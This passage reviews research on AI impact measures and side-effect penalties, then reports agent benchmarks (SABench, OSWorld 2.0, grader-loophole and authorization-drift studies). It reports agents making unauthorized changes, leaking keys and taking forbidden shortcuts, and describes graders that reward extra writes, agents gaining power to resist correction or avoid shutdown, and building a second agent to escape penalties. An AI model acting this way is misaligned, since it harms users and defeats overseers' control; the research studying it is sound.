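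The attainable utility measure depends on which auxiliary goals are used. If the only goal were "all ten vases are whole", the measure would be 1 for one or more broken vases, like unreachability. If there were instead one goal for each of the 1,024 states, worth 1 for reaching that state, the measure would equal relative reachability in this example.

Unlike the count, undiscounted relative reachability also ignores changes that the agent can reverse. If an agent moves a vase to another shelf and could move it back, the count is 1 and relative reachability is 0.

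### Why a plain count fails

The count works well for vases in a closed room because breaking one has no effect on the others. In a connected world, small disturbances spread. Suppose influence crosses one edge per second in the heating-controller world, and every temperature and voltage responds at least slightly to its neighbours. Ten seconds after the controller switches on the boiler, 15 other variables differ from what they would have been. After 99 seconds, every variable except the vase differs, for a count of 104. If the controller instead sent a surge that broke the vase, the count would be 105, so it barely distinguishes ordinary heating from heating that also breaks the vase.

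One remedy is to ignore small differences. If only temperature changes of at least half a degree and voltage changes of at least 1% count, switching on the boiler might count as changing only the boiler, the room and the sensor. Someone then has to choose a tolerance for every variable.

Tolerances are not enough in a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow into large ones. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives the example of lifting a finger. Its effect on the weather could eventually delay a child's conception by seconds, so that a different person is born and history changes. A count of differences would include all the later ones as effects of lifting the finger.

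Counting only large objects does not solve the problem either. In another example from Naiff and Goel, an AI learns that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. This change would displace far more mass than the death of every human, so a useful measure must give more weight to the things people care about.

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), Turner, posting as TurnTrout, rejected defining impact mainly by changes in the state of the world. The attainable utility approach instead defines impact by changes in what an agent can achieve.

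### Billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, kept the comparison between states of the world but made it coarser. They proposed describing the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all these quantities match. This method, called coarse-graining, ignores finer details such as the positions of atoms.

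The variables have to be numerous and varied enough that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. They should not include anything that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity consumption. They could include a whole country's electricity consumption if the AI's share is too small to notice.

The AI maximises

U = u − μR,

where u is its task, R is the penalty and μ is the weight. The task has a maximum value, so that a huge gain in u cannot justify a huge impact. The baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. To give this event a definite probability, the switch-on signal could pass through a wire in an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X mean that the signal gets through and ¬X that it does not. One version of the penalty is

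R = max_v |P(v | X) − P(v | ¬X)|,

where v runs over all possible combinations of the chosen variables.

The AI only has to estimate how its own activity changes the variables' probabilities, not measure the variables themselves, which helps with chaotic effects. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because the voter has apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. A count of the changes would include everything that follows from the result. But if nobody could have predicted the effect of the apricots, making breakfast hardly changes Alice's probability of winning, so the penalty is small.

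The formula with a maximum can miss large changes when there are many variables. Suppose 20 yes-or-no variables behave like independent fair coins when the AI is off, so each combination has a probability of about one in a million. If the AI sets ten of them to "yes" and leaves the rest alone, each combination that remains possible has a probability of 1/1,024, so R is only about 0.001. If it sets all 20, R is almost 1. An AI could therefore control half the variables with almost no penalty. Comparing the variables one at a time would show a difference of 0.5 in each of the ten. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other formulas, including softer versions of the maximum.

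Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent under an impact penalty has more reason to do nothing when it can foresee more consequences of ordinary actions. Making the agent worse at prediction would not help, because it needs to predict side effects to avoid them.

### When the true goal comes later

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) offers a reason for an agent to preserve its ability to do things nobody has asked for, as attainable utility penalties encourage. In its model, the agent starts with only a probability for each possible goal. A person later reveals the true goal, and the agent then pursues it as well as it can. Until then, the best policy balances the average reward over the possible goals against the agent's future ability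 to pursue whichever one is revealed.

If the person reveals the goal with the same probability p at every step, the agent can find its best policy by maximising

R̄(s) − (p/(1 − p))·E[V(s°) − V(s)],

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ, where γ is the original discount factor. R̄ is the average reward over the possible goals. V(s) is the most the agent could earn from state s if it knew the goal, and s° is the state it would be in if it had done nothing from the start. The expectation covers the possible goals and any chance events in s°.

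In this formula, the penalty's weight is p/(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when p is 1% and 1 when p is 50%. An agent that expects to learn its true goal soon should therefore put more weight on keeping its options open. In the room of vases, if the true goal is equally likely to be about any one of k vases, breaking j of them reduces the agent's expected value by j/k, which equals the attainable-utility score.

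However, the state s° does not depend on the agent's actions, so V(s°) has no effect on which policy is best. The formula therefore rewards gains in ability as much as it penalises losses. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent in a shared environment might gain enough ability to prevent people from correcting it.

The researchers also compared an agent that had an attainable-utility penalty with an ordinary agent in two gridworlds. One contained a crate that could get stuck in a corner, and the other a person who paced back and forth. The agents pursued the same simple task for ten steps, then switched to the true goal. Over 1,000 random goals in the crate world, the penalised agent scored higher 78% of the time, and its average lead across all the goals was 15.59. In the world with the person, it scored higher only 49% of the time, and its average lead was 1.22. The researchers did not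 know why the results differed.

They then tried a goal that rewarded the task and penalised the side effect. The agent with the impact penalty led by 472 in the crate world and 495 in the other. When they reversed the goal, so that the side effect became desirable, that agent trailed by only 2 and 20. The impact penalty therefore helped much more under the first goal than it hurt under the reversed one.

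Turner and colleagues did not derive any existing penalty from their model. They still called the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science".

### Later arguments about baselines

The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting, which is sometimes desirable. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase in the baseline too, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to close the door. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never left the house, the vase stays intact in that world,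 and the agent avoids a penalty by closing the door.

The paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline from the start of the episode. It combines this with an extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, but only tasks that would also have been possible if the agent had done nothing. In a world without chance, if the agent needs n steps for a future task and an agent starting from the baseline needs n′, the value of that task is

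γ^max(n, n′).

The agent gains nothing by making n smaller than n′, so it has no reason to save the sushi for a future task. The paper defines an interference incentive as a case where, with no task to complete, some policy earns more of the extra reward than doing nothing. It proves that its method creates no such incentive in deterministic environments, where the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

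To stop an agent from putting the rescued vase back on the belt, Krakovna, posting as Vika in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), suggested rewarding the agent only while the task remains done. Putting the vase back would then end the reward. Lindner and colleagues object that:

- a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh other side effects
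- many tasks have no single state in which they are finished
- an agent that keeps earning after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph to distinguish good offsetting from bad. The agent should not undo consequences of achieving its goal, such as the vase being safe, but it may undo other effects, such as the open door. This requires a causal graph of the environment and a task with a clear goal state. Naiff and Goel add that undoing an old change can do more harm than undoing a recent one, because people may have come to rely on it.

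Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. On a winding road, a driverless car that does nothing will crash, so under the stepwise baseline the car gets no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. In a comment on Krakovna's post, Shimi asked whether an impact measure should also judge how good its baseline is. Krakovna replied that the baseline is meant to exclude effects the agent did not cause, and that specifying what should happen usually requires human input about the particular environment. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes baselines in this literature as reference points for measuring impact, not for judging performance.

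In another comment, Armstrong called the stepwise penalty inconsistent over time. In the door example, the broken vase counts as an effect of the agent's action until the door opens, and as the default outcome afterwards. Researchers have continued to use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, combines it with a penalty that applies only to harmful effects.

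### Whose options, and which changes

Attainable utility measures changes in what the agent itself can achieve, which makes it less sensitive to distant damage. If an auxiliary goal rewards each second that a vase is whole, with the same 10% discount per second as in the earlier vase example, breaking a nearby vase within a second reduces the total reward the agent can attain from 10 to 1. Breaking the vase 100 edges away reduces it by less than 0.0003. In the comments under Krakovna's post, Turner acknowledged that vases on the other side of the planet would never show up in the calculation.

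The same limitation applies to people whose options differ from the agent's. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the attainable utility and future-task methods protect the agent's own options. It instead gives limits on harm to others priority over the agent's task.

An agent might also get around these measures by building a second agent. Naiff and Goel report Armstrong's argument that a penalty on gains in the first agent's abilities does not constrain the second agent, as long as the first does not control it. A penalty on losses is harder to avoid this way. Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse-grained penalty applies to changes in the world whoever makes them, so building a second agent does not by itself avoid it.

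None of these measures can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones without further information. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant run by an AI that is penalized according to the total mass of waste the plant releases. The AI may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. Increasing the penalty's weight does not help, because the plant either stops working or still risks releasing the toxic waste.

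Koen Holtman, another commenter on Krakovna's post, asked how such an agent should compare running over one person, several pigeons or several cats. Krakovna doubted that impact measures could do without such distinctions entirely, but expected agents to learn many of them by observing the world. Turner thought the more important purpose of impact measures was to prevent catastrophic power-seeking, which might not require these distinctions.

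### Choosing the weight

If the penalty's weight is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the penalty has little effect. A designer could start with a very high weight and reduce it until the agent does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the designer might take a million steps through the range where the agent does nothing and then step over the safe range into the dangerous one. There may be no safe range, because if people notice that the agent has done anything, their reactions could affect economic policy or the future of AI research.

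They suggest ways to allow one intended effect while keeping the penalty high. In one example, people want to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical, and each AI's objective counts only what happens if the other is off. The laser would then miss, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact by that measure. In fact both AIs are on, so the laser gets both coordinates and saves the Earth. The scheme fails if the AIs can observe each other.

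Other researchers have tried to avoid choosing a fixed weight. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks an attainable-utility penalty above the task, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh it. Such an agent may give up on a task if every way of doing it affects the auxiliary goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) raises the weight after observed failures and lowers it after safe actions. This keeps the long-run failure rate near a chosen target if a high enough weight eventually prevents failures.

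### Reading and changing

How much of the world an objective reads and how much an agent changes in pursuing it can vary separately:

| | The agent changes little | The agent changes much |
|---|---|---|
| The objective reads little | "The vase is whole." The controller leaves everything off. | "This email account receives no spam." A powerful AI shuts down the internet. |
| The objective reads much | "All 106 variables are in their normal range." They already are, so the controller does nothing. | "As many houses as possible are warm." The controller heats all 1,000 houses in a town. |

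The spam example comes from Armstrong and Levinstein, who point out that shutting down the internet is compatible with filtering spam.

The objective and the world model determine how much of the world the objective depends on, but how much an agent changes also depends on its abilities and situation. If a storm damaged 50 of the substations, a controller able to repair them would have to change at least 50 variables to get all 106 back to normal, although the objective would be the same.

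A limit on an objective's radius or volume cannot replace an impact penalty. The sensor goal would pass almost any such limit, but it could still lead the controller to trip the neighbours' heaters on a night when the grid is overloaded. The same limit could rule out the vase goal, even though that goal may need no action at all.

A limit on what an objective can depend on can even rule out an impact penalty, because an objective has to depend on distant things to discourage changes to them. Suppose we take the sensor goal and subtract β for every variable in the small world that differs from a fixed baseline. The combined objective depends on all 106 variables, so its radius rises from 1 to 100. If Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables includes the rotation of Io, the objective of a spam filter with their penalty depends on something as far away as Jupiter, although the AI only has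 to estimate the variables.

A short time horizon limits which variables an agent has a reason to control, but not its side effects. If the sensor goal applies only three seconds after the controller's decision, the controller can have a control incentive on at most three variables. But switching on the boiler can affect eight variables in those three seconds and many more later.

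## Side effects measured in software agents

Researchers can list everything an agent changes in a software environment, which nobody can do for a heating controller in a real town. Files, database rows and mailbox messages are countable, and a program can log each change to them. Researchers can also restore the same starting state before every run. They can then compare the records that decide whether an agent passes a task with the records the agent changes while doing it.

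### What a grader reads and what an agent changes

A grader is a program that decides whether an agent completed a task, so it is an objective and has a support. Each possible record counts as a variable, and "absent" is one of its values. Creating or deleting a record therefore changes the value of its variable.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a meeting to three o'clock and tell the two other people attending. The grader reads three records: the meeting's time and the message to each person. The agent gets all three right. It also cancels the booking for the old room and closes a support ticket that mentions the meeting, so it alters five records in total. If G is the set the grader reads and C is the set the agent changes, the gap is

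C \ G = {room booking, ticket},

the changes that lie outside what the grader reads. The agent passes, and it would have passed whatever it did to those two records.

A change in the gap is not always harmful, since the user may well have wanted the old room released. Separating welcome changes from unwelcome ones requires another set, P, of permitted changes. If P contains the three requested changes and the room booking, the only unauthorized change is the closed ticket.

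### Permitted changes in office tasks

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABench in October, a benchmark of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a request, a starting state, conditions that the end state must meet, and a permitted set, which lists the writes the user has authorized. A write is any action that changes something. SABench describes each write by its tool, action, target and changed fields, and by whether it reaches anyone outside the workspace.

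The only exception to the list is for bookkeeping. An agent may mark an email as read if it also does something else with that email, such as replying to or archiving it. Every write to a calendar or ticket needs explicit authorization.

A program, not a person or AI model, judges the runs. It extracts the successful writes from the log, repeats them in order on a copy of the starting state, and tests whether the result meets the goal. It also compares each write with the permitted list. In one task, the user asks for a response to a client's complaint, and the list permits only a reply to the sender. Four of the 11 models tested met the goal but also made an unauthorized change by commenting on an open ticket about the same complaint.

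Each task contains one of four traps: a request that fits two objects equally well, a lookalike near the right object, a change that may prompt the agent to notify outsiders, or a related record that may prompt it to do extra work. The researchers ran 11 frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both since superseded), once on each task.

| Runs | Number | Share with an unauthorized change |
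|---|---|---|
| All | 2,211 | 15.2% |
| Goal met | 1,972 | 12.8% |
| Ambiguous request | 495 | 38.8% |
| Clear request | 1,716 | 8.4% |
| Clear request, goal met | 1,477 | 4.1% |

The 12.8% figure is easy to misread because every run on an ambiguous task counts as having met its goal. When a request is ambiguous, the agent should ask before doing anything, so the permitted set is empty and the task has no goal conditions. These tasks account for 192 of the 252 runs that met the goal and made an unauthorized change.

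When the request was clear, agents made unauthorized changes in 36% of the runs that missed the goal (85 of 239), compared with 4% of the runs that met it (60 of 1,477). For example, an agent that replies to the wrong email both fails the task and makes a change nobody asked for.

Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorized changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro made them in 5.5% of its runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%. The rate was about 22% when the target belonged to a recurring series, an email thread or a group of linked tickets, compared with 9% when it was largely unconnected to other records. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so these connections may not be the cause.

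All these rates depend on where the benchmark draws its boundary. Three people who did not know the benchmark's verdicts judged 106 writes. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. The benchmark forbids the other six, but most of the judges would have allowed them, so the boundary is somewhat strict. If only changes visible outside the workspace count, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%.

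An agent could avoid every unauthorized change by always asking first, much as an agent under a very heavy impact penalty does nothing. The researchers told three models to check with the user before any external write or any write to an object the user had not named. Unauthorized changes fell by 52% to 71%, but the share of runs that met the goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

### Forbidden outcomes on a desktop computer

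*OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026) tests agents that operate a whole desktop computer. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. It uses eight checks for specific bad outcomes rather than a list of what an agent may change. The checks cover leaked passwords or keys, excessive disk use, damaged documents, new members of privileged user groups, leftover background processes, and three kinds of weakened security protection.

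The paper says these checks cover "a subset" of the tasks, without giving a number. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page instead describes eight checks on every run, scored separately from task completion. The paper reports individual cases rather than a failure rate. In one case, an agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site with a secret key still in one of its files. In another, an agent saw that about 398 MB of disk space remained, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and ended with a full disk.

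The researchers counted risky methods across 216 runs, half by GPT-5.5 and half by Claude Opus 4.7. The agents extracted hidden application data in 30 runs and bypassed the visible interface in 72, for example by force-quitting programs or changing system settings. These figures describe how the agents worked, and a method such as reading hidden data need not change any record.

OSWorld 2.0 checks for a list of forbidden outcomes, so an agent that emailed the wrong client could pass all eight of its checks. SABench flags any change that isn't on its list of permitted changes, even a harmless comment on a ticket. OSWorld 2.0 also scores only the final state of the machine, as Mengqi Yuan, one of its developers, explained in a talk published as Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). If an agent deletes a file and then restores it, the final state shows neither step, but a log of writes like SABench's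 would show both.

### Graders that accept extra changes

Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested whether the graders check both that an agent achieved the requested result and that everything else stayed the same. Programmers call these two requirements the postcondition and the frame condition. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, such as payments and music, and WorkArena has agents fill in forms and order items in business software.

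Abrich took a correct run and edited it by hand. Some edits left out requested work or changed a requested value, while others added changes nobody had requested. Abrich inspected the stored data separately to see what each edit had done, then ran the benchmark's own grader.

| Benchmark and edit | Graded runs | Rejected | Accepted, confirmed wrong | Accepted, harmless or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
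| AppWorld, missing or wrong work | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| AppWorld, repeated write | 48 | 9 | 6 | 33 |
| WorkArena, missing or wrong work | 93 | 84 | 0 | 9 |
| WorkArena, extra field filled in | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

In the 33 unconfirmed cases, the benchmark's counters recorded no further change when the write was repeated. In the nine harmless cases, the omitted value was already the form's default. Another 48 planned WorkArena comparisons gave no usable result. The grader accepted the 36 runs when it ran only once, after the agent submitted the form. When it also ran after every field entry, it detected 16 of 24 extra fields.

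The extra form field had no effect on the verdict, so it lies outside what the grader effectively reads. The repeated write creates a record of a kind that AppWorld's tests do read, but the tests for the affected tasks never count the new records. A grader can therefore miss an unwanted change even when the gap is empty, if it accepts too many values of the records it reads. With a count added, the tests rejected all six repeated writes and accepted all six correct runs.

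These errors could affect training as well as test scores. Three published methods train agents on a set of AppWorld tasks that includes some of the affected ones, and they compute rewards from the tests. A run with the repeated write would therefore receive the same reward as a correct run, so training would not discourage the repeat.

Abrich trained no agents and wrote the edits after reading the graders' code, so the counts do not show how often graders are wrong in general. Agents do sometimes repeat writes unprompted. Among 249 older AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 29 made the same request call twice, though all 29 failed their tasks.

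### Tasks chosen to tempt

Other benchmarks report much higher rates because they select tasks where agents are likely to overstep. For *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) had AI models make small changes to ordinary coding tasks and write a test for one specific harm in each. They kept a task only if an agent had completed it and caused the harm, then chose the best 150 of 1,046 candidates. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run twice without adding them again. An agent prevented the duplication by emptying the first file.

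Newer agents not used to build the benchmark, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of these tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm in question. This shows that stronger agents also cause harm on tasks where weaker ones did. It is weak evidence about ordinary coding, though, because every task had already led at least one agent to cause harm.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks with limits on data, tools, scope and time. Each task offers a permitted route and a tempting unauthorized shortcut. Across 13 models, the more capable ones overstepped more often, and the most capable group did so at rates of 43% to 61%. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so most of the violations were avoidable.

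### What the counts leave out

All these measures cover only the state that the benchmark records. SABench records that an agent sent an email to the wrong person, but the recipient is fictional, so the email has no later effects to measure. The benchmark also doesn't track reading, so it records no side effect when an agent opens a confidential message without being asked to.

The evaluation also misses delayed effects because it stops when the agent finishes. For example, a company might lose a contract a month after an agent wrongly cancels a meeting. OSWorld 2.0 indirectly covers some delayed effects, because a weakened security setting or a leftover process could persist and cause trouble later.

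The counts are also a poor measure of how much each change matters. SABench counts one run with an unauthorized change whether the agent adds an extra comment to an internal ticket or cancels a whole series of meetings. The benchmark separates internal changes from those visible outside, but it does not estimate severity.

Baseline-based impact penalties penalize deviations from a baseline, which can include the reply a user asked for. A permitted set exempts requested changes, but someone must write a new one for every task. A log of the agent's own writes also removes the need for a baseline. This would help in OSWorld 2.0, where new messages arrive during some tasks and a comparison with the starting state would wrongly attribute them to the agent. However, a penalty can depend on how easily the agent can undo a change, while SABench's result is the same either way. A penalty that uses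 inaction rollouts can also cover predicted delayed effects. The approaches can be combined, and Abrich suggests using a comparison of end states as a penalty in an agent's reward.

### Blast radius

These benchmark studies count unauthorized changes, or runs that contain them. None measures radius (how far each changed record is from the agent) or volume (how many records a grader would have to visit). The closest measurements come from work on an action's "blast radius", the engineering term for how much of a system the action could damage.

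Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, studied a web application made of many small services that depend on one another. When a service fails, their system asks an AI model for possible repairs and tries each one in a simulated copy. It scores a repair a by

B(a) = Σ_s w(s)·p(s | a),

where s runs over the services within three links of the one under repair. The weight w(s) is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the fraction of the simulated time in which the service runs markedly worse. If three services with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 run worse for 10%, 40% and 100% of the time, the score is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5.

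This score combines a limit on distance with a weighted count, so it resembles both radius and size. But it describes the effects of an action rather than what an objective depends on, and it measures distance from the service under repair rather than from the agent. Cai and colleagues set the limit at three links because services further away accounted for less than 2% of the degradation in a pilot study. That is consistent with influence fading over distance, but they tested only one application. The method also assumes that its dependency map is complete.

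Other definitions of blast radius concern access or structure. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how AI agents receive and use permissions, describes one approach that counts every resource a user or program can reach in a graph of permissions. If the graph is complete, this count is an upper bound on the resources an agent can change directly, but the agent may touch only a small fraction of them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines a distance between two actions, based on their targets' positions in a tree of a company's resources and how sensitive those resources are. Two actions on the same resource are at distance zero, even if one reads a file and the other deletes it.
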